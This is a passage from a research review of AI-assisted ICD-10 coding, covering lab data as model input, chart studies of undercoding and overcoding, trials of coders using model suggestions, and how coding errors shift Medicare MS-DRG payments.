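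Acute kidney failure, the category that depends most directly on a laboratory value, had the second-lowest accuracy even with both inputs. (Alcohol intoxication, with seven test cases, had the lowest.) The classifier correctly identified 66% of the 240 kidney failure cases and misclassified 64 as infection. Severe infections often damage the kidneys, so a patient may well have both conditions. Creatinine can show that the kidneys failed, but not which condition was the main reason for the admission.

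The experiment did not isolate the effect of laboratory results, because the structured text also listed prescriptions, and chemotherapy drugs reveal a chemotherapy admission. The text contained no vital signs. The experiment also did not cover secondary diagnoses, where an overlooked sodium or creatinine value would usually matter for payment.

### Adding more of the written record

In *Model selection meets clinical semantics*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of giving a model more text from each discharge summary. They used 125,820 summaries from a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, where summaries follow a national template with separate sections. They fine-tuned BioMistral, a small open medical model, first on the discharge diagnosis section alone and then on up to five sections.

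The model's micro-F1 was 0.787 with only the discharge diagnosis and 0.802 with all five sections. Medical history helped most, and operation notes by themselves slightly lowered the score. Coders at the hospital said they use operation notes mainly for procedure codes.

On newer summaries from the same hospital, adding the five sections raised F1 from 0.764 to 0.779 and the share of correct principal diagnoses from 62.7% to 72.8%. By then the coders were using a prototype of the system, so they may have taken some of the reference codes from its suggestions. At a second hospital, where this problem did not arise, F1 rose from 0.626 to 0.636.

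None of the five sections was a laboratory table, so the study tests the value of added context, not of measurements. Still, the high starting score shows that the doctor's list of diagnoses was enough for most of the codes, as one would expect if coders work mainly from what doctors state. The coders Dai and colleagues consulted confirmed that this list is their main basis for coding.

### Which codes should gain most

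An average over all codes can hide a large gain on a few. Laboratory values might help a model predict codes for anemia, low platelets or abnormal potassium, but they don't show whether a patient used to smoke. One way to find codes that might benefit is to check which ones models predict badly from discharge summaries alone.

In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) trained a classifier on 79,742 MIMIC-IV summaries and reported its F1 score on each of 50 common codes. The table shows some of these scores.

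| Condition | Code | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothyroidism | E03.9 | 0.898 |
| High blood pressure | I10 | 0.870 |
| Acute kidney failure | N17.9 | 0.775 |
| Anemia from acute blood loss | D62 | 0.732 |
| Low sodium | E87.1 | 0.687 |
| High potassium | E87.5 | 0.655 |
| Low potassium | E87.6 | 0.606 |
| Acidosis | E87.2 | 0.570 |
| Constipation | K59.00 | 0.551 |
| Former smoker | Z87.891 | 0.545 |
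| Anemia, unspecified | D64.9 | 0.498 |
| Low platelets | D69.6 | 0.489 |
| Raised white cell count | D72.829 | 0.457 |

The three lowest scores among all 50 codes belong to conditions defined by a blood count, but the lack of a blood count may not explain those scores. Diagnosing acute kidney failure also depends on a laboratory value, yet the model predicted it fairly well, probably because doctors usually write down a diagnosis that changes the treatment. They are less likely to name a slightly low platelet count. Constipation and past smoking also score badly, although neither is diagnosed with a laboratory test, which suggests that hospitals code minor conditions inconsistently.

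If that is right, adding the values would help less than the table implies. Two patients may both have a hemoglobin of 9, but only the one whose doctor wrote "anemia" has the code. The values would identify both patients as candidates, but a model would still have to guess which one the hospital coded.

Neither of the two experiments with laboratory data reports the obvious test, which is to compare the scores for each code with and without the laboratory tables. Xu and colleagues report scores for individual codes only for their complete system, and Liu and colleagues report results by category on MIMIC-IV only for the combined input.

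### Values that models receive and overlook

Adding a value helps only if the model uses it. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) gave language models 20 published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital and asked the models to analyze the laboratory findings and explain how they related to the patient's symptoms. Physicians then checked the answers.

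The models listed most of the results but often failed to point out the important abnormal ones. One answer about a patient with adenocarcinoma, a type of cancer, left out a markedly raised lactate, a warning sign that tissues are short of oxygen. A coder who relied on that answer would have no reason to send a query about the cause.

The physicians also marked false or unsupported statements in the answers. On the laboratory task, the rate was 18.7% for GPT-4o and 12.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but 0.25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The seven annotators often disagreed about how to classify an error, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The gap between models from the same year is still strikingly large.

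Models also make the opposite mistake, as when Llama read a normal heart rate as tachycardia in Bai and colleagues' experiment. A system that reads laboratory tables and vital signs needs to avoid both errors while processing far more numbers than a discharge summary contains.

### Why agreement scores miss the value of measurements

All the coding experiments above score a model by its agreement with previously assigned codes. Coders are not allowed to code a result that no provider has interpreted, so a condition that appears in the laboratory table but not in the notes is usually missing from those codes too. Identifying such a condition does not improve a model's score.

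An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a hospital has 100 patients and that the creatinine criteria are a perfect test for acute kidney injury:

- For 60 patients, the notes name the condition and creatinine confirms it.
- For 10, the notes name it but creatinine barely changes.
- For 20, creatinine meets the criteria but the notes do not name the condition.
- For the remaining 10, there is no sign of it in either.

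The hospital bills N17.9 for the 70 patients whose notes name the condition, but 80 patients have it. The table compares three models that make no reading mistakes.

| Model | Patients given N17.9 | F1 against billed codes | F1 against the patients' true condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes from the notes | 70 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Codes from creatinine | 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Codes from the notes and drafts queries for the 30 mismatches | 70 | 1.00 | 0.80 until doctors answer |

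The first and third models are tied on the usual benchmark, although only the third would lead to better records. If the doctors' answers all agreed with the creatinine values, the hospital would add 20 codes and remove 10. The corrected list would have an F1 of 0.80 against the original bill, so the improvement would lower the benchmark score.

Agreement scores can also overstate the usefulness of laboratory values, because a model gets credit whenever it guesses a billed N17.9 from the creatinine alone. Such guesses may account for some of the small gains in the experiments above.

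A fairer test would separately score whether the model's codes follow from the documentation and whether it sends the right questions to the doctor. Scoring the questions would require a clinician to judge each mismatch between notes and measurements.

### Letting the model ask the clinician

The October 2026 experiment by Cohen and colleagues comes closest to testing the second of these. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a list of codes, asked one question of at most 20 words, received an answer of at most five words and revised the list. The loop could repeat up to five times, and the model could decline to ask.

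They tested this on recordings of the 3,000 primary-care visits and on 8,066 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. They also tested it on 120 simulated visits from a public dataset, after making some physical details vague, such as changing "8 cm" to "about this much". The table shows micro-F1 out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Primary-care visits | MIMIC-IV summaries | Simulated visits, details blurred |
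|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.4 | 41.9 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 41.3 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 47.8 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 47.6 | 45.3 |

The first question brought the largest gain in all three sets. It added 7.3 points on the primary-care visits and 4.1 on the MIMIC-IV summaries, both far more than the gain from laboratory flags in 2018. The blurred visits also provide a rare direct measure of how much missing physical details lower the score. Without questions, the model scored 43.9 on the original version of these visits and 7.8 points lower on the blurred version.

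However, Claude Opus 4.6 also played the clinician, and it could see the descriptions of the correct codes. This explains why asking five questions about the blurred visits gave a higher score (45.3) than using the intact visits without questions (43.9). Some of the answers must have supplied more than the blurred details. Cohen and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, since a real doctor may be mistaken, busy or unwilling to answer.

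Even with such a helpful respondent, about 9% of the coding questions lowered the score. Cohen and colleagues examined these cases together with similar ones from a note-writing task. In 39% of them, the model asked about something already settled in the draft or transcript. In 40%, the answer added nothing new, but the model rewrote its output anyway. In 32%, the answer supplied a detail that the source did not document, such as the side of the body. The model would avoid many of these errors if it didn't ask about settled facts and didn't change the codes after an answer that added nothing.

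The questions that helped with coding were also harder to answer. When Cohen and colleagues limited the loop to yes-or-no and simple recall questions, note-writing kept nearly all of its improvement, but coding did not. Coding needed questions with several options, such as how acute a condition was or exactly where it was. These questions take more of a doctor's time, which the experiment did not measure.

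The model generated its questions from only a transcript or a discharge summary. Without a laboratory table, it could not detect that creatinine had doubled on the third day or generate a question about the cause.

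## Chart studies: how often assigned codes disagree with laboratory results and measurements

Adding laboratory values to a model's input has so far brought its codes only slightly closer to the hospital's, partly because the hospital's codes often disagree with those values. Epidemiologists have measured how often the two disagree, because they use billing codes to count diseases and need to know how reliable the codes are. They choose a condition defined by a measurement, find the patients who meet the definition, and check which of them have the code.

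*Sensitivity* is the share of patients meeting the measurement-based definition who have the code, so it is low when many patients have a condition that nobody coded. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of patients with the code who meet the definition, so it is low when measurements don't support many of the coded diagnoses. Sensitivity and PPV are equivalent to recall and precision, with measurements instead of reference codes as the standard.

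The figures from these studies show how many codes would come into question if someone checked them against the measurements, but not what a model would do, because doctors or professional coders assigned the codes.

### Codes compared with measurements

Low sodium is the simplest diagnosis to check, because a single blood value defines it. Okada, Yamana and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic validity and solute-corrected prevalence for hyponatremia and hypernatremia*, examined 1,813,356 admissions to about 95 Japanese hospitals. Sodium fell below 135 mmol/L in 419,470 of them, but only 18,378 had the code for low sodium, E87.1. The code was correct in 92.5% of the admissions that had it. Most of the missed cases were mild, since the median lowest value among the low-sodium patients was 132. But even in the severe range, below 125, only 23.8% of patients had the code.

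(The paper also gives E87.2 as the code for high sodium. E87.2 means acidosis, and the code for high sodium is E87.0. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because 96.5% of the patients with the code did have high sodium.)

Identifying acute kidney injury from creatinine requires a baseline value as well as a peak. Sato, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients*, used the average of each patient's outpatient values from the year before surgery, which is a better baseline than most studies have. Of 7,374 surgical patients at three Japanese hospitals, 663 met the creatinine criteria, 35 had the code for acute kidney injury, and 27 had both. So 636 of the 663 injuries had no code, and 8 of the 35 coded patients did not meet the criteria.

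No single measurement defines sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023), trained physicians reviewed 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals. Only 34.4% of the patients who met the criteria for severe sepsis had the code for it, and the sensitivity of sepsis coding ranged from 10.7% to 58.5% between hospitals. Patients with the code died in hospital more often than all patients who met the criteria (41.9% against 27.8%), so sicker patients were more likely to have the code. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* found a similar gap in 2019 data, where 4.1% of hospital patients had sepsis according to record review and 1.0% according to explicit codes.

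Insurance claims often lack an obesity code even when the patient's measured body mass index shows obesity. *Validity and Predictors of Medical Claims Coding for the Identification of Patients* (Kuti, Richard and colleagues, 2026) compared the body mass index of 2,218,115 insured American adults with their claims, including those for outpatient visits. Of the 966,427 with an index of 30 or more, 39.4% had an obesity code within 60 days of the measurement. The study counted codes that record only the body mass index as obesity codes, so the share whose provider had diagnosed obesity may be lower.

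The evidence on malnutrition and anemia is weaker. The best-known figures on malnutrition come from *Hospitals Overbilled Medicare $1 Billion by Incorrectly Assigning Severe Malnutrition Diagnosis Codes* (2020), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. The auditors started from claims that already had the code, so they could not count cases that hospitals missed. For anemia, *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* reports a positive predictive value of 0.9 at the University of California, Los Angeles, but reviewers judged each case from the whole chart rather than from hemoglobin alone.

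| Condition and study | Sample | Criterion | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sodium, Okada and colleagues | 1,813,356 admissions, Japan | Sodium below 135 mmol/L | 4.1% | 92.5% |
| Acute kidney injury, Sato and colleagues | 7,374 surgical patients, Japan | Creatinine up by 0.3 mg/dL in two days, or to 1.5 times baseline | 4.1% | 77.1% |
| Severe sepsis, Schwarzkopf and colleagues | 10,334 charts, Germany | Physicians' review of the chart | 34.4% | 83.3% |
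| Obesity, Kuti and colleagues | 2,218,115 insured adults, US | Body mass index of 30 or more | 39.4% | 95.6% |
| Severe malnutrition, HHS OIG | 200 Medicare claims with the code, US | Auditors' medical and coding review | not measured | 13.5% |

The two figures of 4.1% are at the low end. *Optimizing administrative datasets to examine acute kidney injury* cites a review of American and Canadian data from 1987 to 2004 in which the sensitivity of kidney injury codes ranged from 15% to 81%, with a median of 29%.

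### Conditions that nobody coded

Codes are missing more often when a condition is milder. *Acute kidney injury and its progression in hospitalized patients*, a German study, found no N17 code for 68.1% of patients with the mildest stage of kidney injury, 41.0% at the middle stage and 22.3% at the most severe. *Identifying acute kidney injury in children* found the code in only 19.7% of 6,272 episodes that had set off an automatic creatinine alert among hospitalized children in England. The odds of a code being present were 8.6 times higher at the most severe stage than at the mildest. Kuti and colleagues found obesity codes within six months of the measurement for 44% of people in the lowest class of obesity and 74% in the highest.

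Some of these omissions are correct. American inpatient rules allow a secondary diagnosis to be coded only if it affected the patient's care, and a sodium of 133 that nobody treated or rechecked doesn't qualify. The gap between measurements and codes is therefore an upper limit on the number of codes wrongly left off bills.

A model shouldn't send a query about every abnormal value. In Okada and colleagues' data, a model that queried every low sodium result would question doctors about 22% of all admissions. The rules on abnormal findings suggest a narrower trigger, an abnormal value that the provider followed up with more tests or treatment. None of the chart studies counted how many of the missing codes would meet that condition.

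A model's ability to add a missing code by itself depends on whether a clinician named the condition. Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, re-examined the same German charts. Only 49.8% of the patients with severe sepsis had the word "sepsis" anywhere in the chart or discharge letter. Of those patients, 56.2% had the code for severe sepsis, compared with 5.5% of the rest.

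About 31% of the severe sepsis patients had the code. A model that coded every patient whose chart named sepsis would raise that to about half, which is a rough upper limit on what better reading of the notes can achieve. Even that estimate is high, because the study counted any mention of sepsis, whether or not the doctor had linked it to organ failure. For the other half, the model would have to detect the pattern in the measurements and send the doctor a query.

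Queries may find less to add for kidney injury. *Underdocumentation of laboratory-defined acute kidney injury in internal medicine wards* (Levin-Iaina, Zalum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 patients at one Israeli hospital whose creatinine showed kidney injury. For 39 of them (24.2%), the records did not mention the injury. The share that would need a query is probably higher, because the study accepted phrases such as "acute rise in creatinine" as documentation, and an American coder could not assign N17.9 from those words. The sample also seems to lack mild cases. Only 161 of 3,523 patients with repeated creatinine tests qualified, and even the undocumented ones had a median peak creatinine of 2.2 mg/dL.

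Obesity needs a query too, because a model can't code it from the body mass index alone. The provider has to document the diagnosis.

Inferring a diagnosis without asking the clinician finds more cases but also produces more false positives. Researchers who want to find uncoded sepsis sometimes use the Angus definition, which counts every patient with one code for an infection and another for organ dysfunction. When Schwarzkopf and colleagues applied it to their sample, sensitivity rose from 34.4% to 72.7%, but PPV fell from 83.3% to 35.0%. An infected patient's kidneys can fail for reasons other than sepsis, such as dehydration or a drug. A model that inferred sepsis from pneumonia and a high creatinine would also produce false positives, which would go on bills as unsupported codes.

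### Coded diagnoses that the measurements do not support

Errors in the other direction are usually less common. At one English hospital, *The accuracy of diagnostic coding for acute kidney injury in England* found that 95% of coded cases met the creatinine criteria. In Sweden, *Validation of ICD-10 codes used to identify the main reason for hospitalization* found that 96% of patients with low sodium coded as their principal diagnosis did have it as their main problem. Secondary diagnoses seem less reliable. Wang and colleagues used a GPT-4o system to check 865,079 codes in MIMIC-IV and judged 93.9% of principal diagnoses correct, compared with 83.8% of secondary ones.

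A small error rate among patients without a condition can still produce many wrong codes, because these patients are the large majority. In the German kidney study, 5.3% of patients without acute kidney injury had the N17 code, compared with about 44% of those with it. At these rates, if one patient in ten had kidney injury, more than half of all N17 codes would belong to patients without it. This is probably an overestimate, because the study's staging criteria require a rise in creatinine over 48 hours and can miss an injury that began at home and was already improving on admission.

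A model would need the laboratory table to find these codes, and it should draft a clinical validation query instead of deleting them. But if no provider wrote the diagnosis, the code is a coding error, and a model could catch it from the complete notes alone.

If nobody asks about a code that disagrees with the laboratory results or measurements, the hospital risks an audit. According to ACDIS, the inspector general's malnutrition audit drew 200 claims at random from those in which removing the severe malnutrition code would change the payment group. Hospitals had billed the code correctly on 27 claims. On nine more, the code was wrong, but the record supported another secondary diagnosis that left the payment unchanged. On the remaining 164, the hospital should have used a code for another form of malnutrition or no malnutrition code.

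The 13.5% PPV comes from claims that auditors chose because the malnutrition code increased the payment, which gave hospitals the most reason to overcode. It therefore does not describe all malnutrition codes, or diagnosis codes in general. HHS OIG's *University of Wisconsin Hospitals and Clinics Authority Incorrectly Billed Medicare Inpatient Claims* found that only 10 of 100 such claims at one hospital were billed correctly. But HHS OIG's *Texas Generally Claimed Medicaid Reimbursement for Fee-for-Service Inpatient Hospital Claims* (2024) found that malnutrition claims to Texas Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes, generally met the requirements.

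Wang and colleagues' results suggest that language models could help hospitals find poorly supported codes before an auditor does. In validation, their system recognized 95.4% of correct codes and 85.2% of wrong ones. If those rates held for all 865,079 codes, about a quarter of the flagged codes would be correct, so a coder would have to check each one before anyone removed it.

### Baselines, definitions and payment

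Whether laboratory results support a code can depend on the definition of the condition. *Acute kidney injury—how does automated detection perform?* tested several ways of choosing the baseline creatinine on the same patients. The number counted as having kidney injury ranged from 1,895 to 5,512, depending on the rule. Among the 329 patients with a kidney injury code, the diagnosis was confirmed in 55.9% when the baseline was the lowest creatinine of the previous week, in 87.2% when it was the lowest value from 8 to 365 days earlier, and in 96.7% when all the criteria were combined.

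An insurer that checked only the past week's results could therefore dispute almost half of these codes, while a hospital with a year of outpatient results could defend nearly all of them. A model that checks diagnoses against creatinine would likewise flag many genuine cases as doubtful if it had only the values from the current stay.

The definition of sepsis has also changed. The older definition, which German coding followed until 2019, relies on signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast heart rate, while the newer one, Sepsis-3, requires organ dysfunction. The choice of clinical criteria changes the result even when researchers apply the same claims method to the same patients. In *Agreement of claims-based methods for identifying sepsis with clinical criteria*, the Angus method had a sensitivity of 53% against a standard organ-failure score and 60% against criteria taken from electronic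 health records.

Payment also affects which codes hospitals assign. Sato and colleagues think that money partly explains why the Japanese hospitals coded so few kidney injuries, because payment there depends on the main diagnosis and doctors gain nothing by recording a complication. They also point out that Japanese doctors record diagnoses at discharge, when many kidneys have already recovered. German hospitals earn more for some complications, and complete coding would have brought in another €1.2 million over three years, according to the German kidney study.

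*Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* describes how awareness and financial incentives have increased sepsis coding in the United States over time. The number of sepsis codes can therefore rise without an increase in sepsis patients. For the same reason, the sensitivity of kidney injury codes in Japan is a poor guide to how many kidney injuries an American hospital leaves uncoded today.

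### A language model's reading of 350 summaries

A study published in the *International Journal of Obesity* in July 2026 compared a language model's reading of discharge summaries with billed codes. According to HCC Buddy's *A new study graded an AI comorbidity reader against billing codes* (2026), the researchers gave the model 350 MIMIC-IV summaries from 341 patients with obesity and asked it to decide, for each summary, whether the patient had type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, hyperlipidemia and obstructive sleep apnea.

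The model's F1 scores against the billed codes ranged from 0.815 to 0.948. For every 100 patients whom both the model and the codes identify as having the condition, an F1 of 0.948 means that about 11 more are identified by only one of the two, and an F1 of 0.815 means about 45 more.

As in the benchmarks on hospital notes, a mismatch does not show whether the model or the billed code was wrong. Abu Dayeh, Jabeen and Beyan also report in *Evidence-Grounded LLM Validation of MIMIC-IV ICD Labels* that many billed codes in MIMIC-IV have no support in the discharge summary.

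The researchers therefore also reviewed all 350 summaries by hand. The model disagreed with this review on about 10 summaries for high blood pressure, 12 for sleep apnea, 13 for diabetes and 48 for hyperlipidemia. HCC Buddy does not explain the hyperlipidemia figure. One possible reason is that many summaries list a statin without naming a lipid disorder, so a reader who infers the diagnosis from the drug would disagree with one who doesn't.

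Hand review shows whether the summary mentions the condition, but a coder has to decide more than that. HCC Buddy points out that the study did not test whether the provider had dealt with the condition during the stay or whether the documentation was specific enough for a code. The researchers want clinical experts to check the results before anyone uses the method in practice.

*Augmenting Structured Diagnoses through Effective Use of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2026) compared both a model's diagnoses and the existing codes with an expert's reading of the notes. The model found 49% of the expert's diagnoses, and 84% of those it listed were right. The existing codes covered only 27% of the expert's diagnoses, but 94% of them were right. On these results, a model that reads notes would fill some of the gaps that the chart studies found, but it would also add more wrong codes than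 people do.

Neither experiment tested a condition that a measurement from the current stay would confirm or rule out. The four conditions in the obesity study are chronic, and doctors have usually diagnosed them years earlier. Such conditions are common among billed codes. Wang and colleagues classed 67.9% of correct secondary diagnoses as historical or baseline conditions and the other 32.1% as active problems that departed from the patient's usual state. New laboratory results and vital signs should matter mainly for the active problems, which include kidney injury, low sodium and sepsis.

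How a model handles these active problems probably depends on its training. A model trained on billed codes learns to omit what coders omit. If the codes come from one hospital, it also learns that hospital's habits, and sepsis coding in Germany shows how much hospitals differ. Giving the model creatinine values may change little, because the codes it learned from often did not reflect them. A model without such training may instead code the abnormal value itself. None of the chart studies compared a model's own codes with creatinine, sodium or body mass index, so the share of each kind of error is unknown.

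## Coders working with model suggestions: which errors reach the final code

A model's mistake does no harm if a coder corrects it before the hospital sends the bill. A wrong or missing code changes the payment only if the coder doesn't correct the mistake, the final list of codes is different as a result, and that difference moves the stay to another MS-DRG.

Researchers have measured the first step many times, and a 2026 study measured the last one for 20 codes. Evidence is missing for the second step. Several groups have timed coders who worked with a model's suggestions, and some have checked the coders' accuracy, but none reports how often the coders accepted, edited or rejected the suggestions.

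The missing number is the share of model mistakes that coders correct, and it could change the number of affected payments several times over. If a model makes 1,000 mistakes, and 40 of them would change the payment group if left in the list, then four payments change when coders correct 90% of the mistakes and 32 change when they correct 20%.

### Which mistakes a coder is likely to notice

Coders probably don't catch all four kinds of error equally well. Software can flag an invented code before the coder sees it. A valid but incorrect code is fairly easy to spot if the screen shows its official title, because "type 1 diabetes" looks wrong next to a note about type 2.

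Unsupported codes are harder to catch. To reject one, the coder has to read the whole record to confirm that no provider documented the diagnosis, which is work the tool is supposed to save. Looking up the code does not help much. Yock and colleagues found that agents had looked up most of the wrong codes they submitted. Omitted codes are even harder to catch because the screen shows nothing to reject.

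Some tools display the passage that supports each suggestion. *MKE-Coder* (2025) tested this with 100 Chinese records, using reference codes set by two coders with more than five years of experience. Two novice and two intermediate coders worked without suggestions, with suggestions from an older model, and with suggestions accompanied by evidence. They thought the evidence made them trust the tool more. The researchers consider it an advantage that a coder can skip the rest of the record when the evidence fully supports a code. This saves time, but the coder will not find a diagnosis the tool missed or a later note that rules out the suggested one.

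### A randomized trial in Norway and Sweden

*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed trial of a coding aid, tested a tool called Easy-ICD. A classifier scores 415 codes for diseases of the digestive system and suggests the five with the highest scores, and a second program adds up to two more. Because the tool picks codes from a list and is not a generative language model, the trial can't show what coders do with invented codes.

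Chomutare and colleagues invited more than 100 coders, and 15 completed the trial. Most had over five years of experience. Each coded ten long discharge summaries, averaging 307 words, and ten short ones, averaging 166. Nine coded the long summaries without the tool and the short ones with it, and the other six did the reverse. A senior Swedish coder set the reference codes.

| Summaries | Tool | Number coded | Median time | Matched the reference |
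|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | No | 90 | 270 seconds | 62% |
| Long | Yes | 60 | 121.5 seconds | 67% |
| Short | No | 60 | 101.5 seconds | 60% |
| Short | Yes | 90 | 119 seconds | 70% |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 123 seconds on a long summary, or 46% of the usual time. The difference in time on short summaries was small and not significant. The gains in accuracy were not significant for either long or short summaries.

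The 46% time saving is probably too high, because the trial compared different groups of people. Six of the nine who coded the long summaries without help were Norwegian, while five of the six who had help were Swedish, and all the summaries were in Swedish. The mostly Swedish group was also faster on the short summaries, which it coded without the tool, and this suggests that it was the faster group regardless of the tool. If the tool saves the same proportion of time on long and short summaries, the four medians imply a saving of about 27%, with the mostly Norwegian group taking about 1.6 times as long as the other on the same work. Chomutare and colleagues expected the tool to help more with long texts, which conflicts with that assumption, but their design can't separate such an effect from a difference in speed between the groups.

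Coders' final codes were still wrong for 47 of 150 summaries with the tool, compared with 58 of 150 without it. Some coders may have accepted a bad suggestion, and others may have passed over a good one. The second explanation is plausible because the classifier's top five suggestions had scored an F1 of 0.88 in earlier testing, so the right code was probably on the screen more often than coders chose it. The trial software logged whether coders accepted, modified or ignored each suggestion, but the published results leave out the counts. The researchers released raw data, so someone may still be able to work them out.

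### Coders in Taiwan

In an older Taiwanese study, *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, eight coders worked first without a classifier's suggestions and then with them. Their median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922, and the median time per case stayed a little under six minutes.

According to Chomutare and colleagues, the classifier's best F1 was about 0.72. Coders who accepted all its suggestions would presumably have scored about the same, so these coders must have corrected many of its errors. The gain was uneven. The coder with the lowest score without the tool improved from 0.652 to 0.892, while the coder with the highest fell from 0.980 to 0.951, and one other coder also did slightly worse. Accepting wrong suggestions could explain the top coder's drop, but so could chance, since anyone who starts at 0.980 has little room to improve.

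*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which ran for 13 weeks in late 2024 during routine work at a hospital in Kaohsiung. It enrolled 11 certified coders, one of whom was close to retirement, did not want to use the AI interface and withdrew. The other ten rotated each week between coding by hand and working with one of three models. Two of the models, PubMedGPT-2 and BioMistral, generate codes as text, and the third, HAN, is a classifier. The analysis covers 10,688 discharge summaries.

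All three models made coding faster. Dai and colleagues also scored the models against the codes that the coders assigned during the trial:

| Model | Share of its codes that matched | Share of the coders' codes it found | Rank by time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT-2 | 70.2% | 42.3% | 1 |
| BioMistral | 78.4% | 72.7% | 2 |
| HAN | 33.5% | 16.6% | 3 |

The most accurate model did not save the most time, and coders worked faster even with HAN, although two thirds of its codes did not match. They may have ignored HAN's suggestions and benefited from its highlighting of key terms, or they may have become faster over the 13 weeks, since the analysis did not adjust for time. Faster coding is therefore not evidence that the suggestions were right.

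The share of summaries coded with AI help rose from 37% in October to 91% in December. This share includes every summary for which coders used the tool, whatever they did with its codes, so it is not an acceptance rate. BioMistral's score of 78.4% is not an acceptance rate either, because coders saw the model's suggestions for only some of the summaries on which the researchers scored it.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the coders stayed accurate, but they report no independent check of the final codes in each workflow. The trial therefore does not show whether coders who worked with a model left more errors in the final codes than those who worked by hand.

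### Mount Sinai's emergency departments

In September 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai published a study comparing diagnosis codes assigned by language models with codes assigned by emergency physicians. Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* summarizes it. The study does not show how models compare with professional coders.

The researchers gave nine models the physician's notes from 500 emergency visits. Each model first described the diagnosis in words. A search then found ten similar descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records, along with how often each occurred, and the model chose one. Emergency physicians and two AI systems judged the codes without knowing whether a model or a physician had assigned them.

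Every model did better with the search than without it, and in many cases better than the physicians.

The study covered only the primary diagnosis of patients who went home. Medicare pays for such visits as outpatient care, without an MS-DRG, so none of these codes could have changed a payment group. Mount Sinai also compared the model's codes with the physicians' codes without showing physicians the model's codes, so the study could not test whether people catch its errors. The hospital group has since begun adding the method to its records system for a pilot.

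### What each error does to a pneumonia bill

Medicare calculates the basic payment for a stay by multiplying the hospital's base rate by the relative weight of the MS-DRG. For example, a base rate of $7,000 and weights of 1.3 for group 193 (pneumonia with an MCC), 0.9 for group 194 (with a CC) and 0.7 for group 195 (with neither) would give payments of $9,100, $6,300 and $4,900. These figures are illustrative because CMS revises the weights every year and base rates differ between hospitals.

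The patient from the first section has pneumonia and no other condition that counts as a CC. The right group is 194 if her doctor documented acute kidney injury and 195 if nobody documented it.

| Mistake in the final list | Right group | Billed group | Change in payment | Stopped by a claims edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury coded as N17.3 (invented) | 194 | None | Unpaid until corrected | Yes |
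| N17.9 left out (omitted) | 194 | 195 | −$1,400 | No |
| N17.1 in place of N17.9 (wrong valid) | 194 | 193 | +$2,800 | No |
| N17.9 from creatinine alone (unsupported) | 195 | 194 | +$1,400 | No |
| E87.1 from a low sodium, next to a correct N17.9 (unsupported) | 194 | 194 | None | No |
| E78.5, hyperlipidemia, left out (omitted) | 194 | 194 | None | No |

A claims edit is an automatic check on a bill. Medicare's version, the Medicare Code Editor, tests whether each diagnosis code is valid and consistent with facts such as the patient's age. It does not check codes against the medical record, so it cannot distinguish a supported N17.9 from an unsupported one.

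An invented code can still cost the hospital money. If someone deletes the invented N17.3 to get the claim through but does not replace it with N17.9, the stay drops to group 195, and no later claims edit will detect the missing code.

A wrong principal diagnosis can do more damage than any error in the table, because it determines the family of payment groups. If a model lists sepsis first for a pneumonia stay and the coder agrees, the stay leaves the pneumonia groups. *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a tool built on GPT-2 with a professional coder on 2,632 discharges from a Taiwanese hospital. The two agreed on the major diagnostic category, the first broad division in assigning a payment group, with a kappa of 0.714. That is good agreement, but it leaves a fair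 number of stays in the wrong division before anyone considers severity.

Other researchers have a model predict the payment group (MS-DRG) directly, without assigning codes first. Given the hospital-course section of the discharge summary, the best model in *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) chose the right group for 54.8% of 26,244 MIMIC-IV stays. An early version trained on less data got the principal diagnosis right in 52.5% of stays, the CC or MCC status in 47.8% and the whole group in 38.5%. No coder reviewed these answers, so the figures don't show how many errors would lead to a wrong payment.

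### How often a missing code changes the payment group

The pneumonia patient is an extreme case because her payment depends on a single code. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, measured how common such cases are. They picked 20 codes that tend to appear in expensive stays, deleted each one from the MIMIC-IV stays that listed it as a secondary diagnosis, and reran Medicare's official grouping software with everything else unchanged.

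For 14 of the 20 codes, the deletion never changed the group. The results for four of the codes show the range:

| Deleted code | Stays | Stays that changed MS-DRG |
|---|---|---|
| I51.1, rupture of the cords of a heart valve | 11 | 72.7% |
| D62, anemia from acute blood loss | 1,565 | 8.6% |
| N17.9, acute kidney failure | 2,988 | 3.6% |
| J95.851, ventilator-associated pneumonia | 114 | 0% |

(The paper describes I51.1 as a septal defect, which is the title of a neighboring code, I51.0.)

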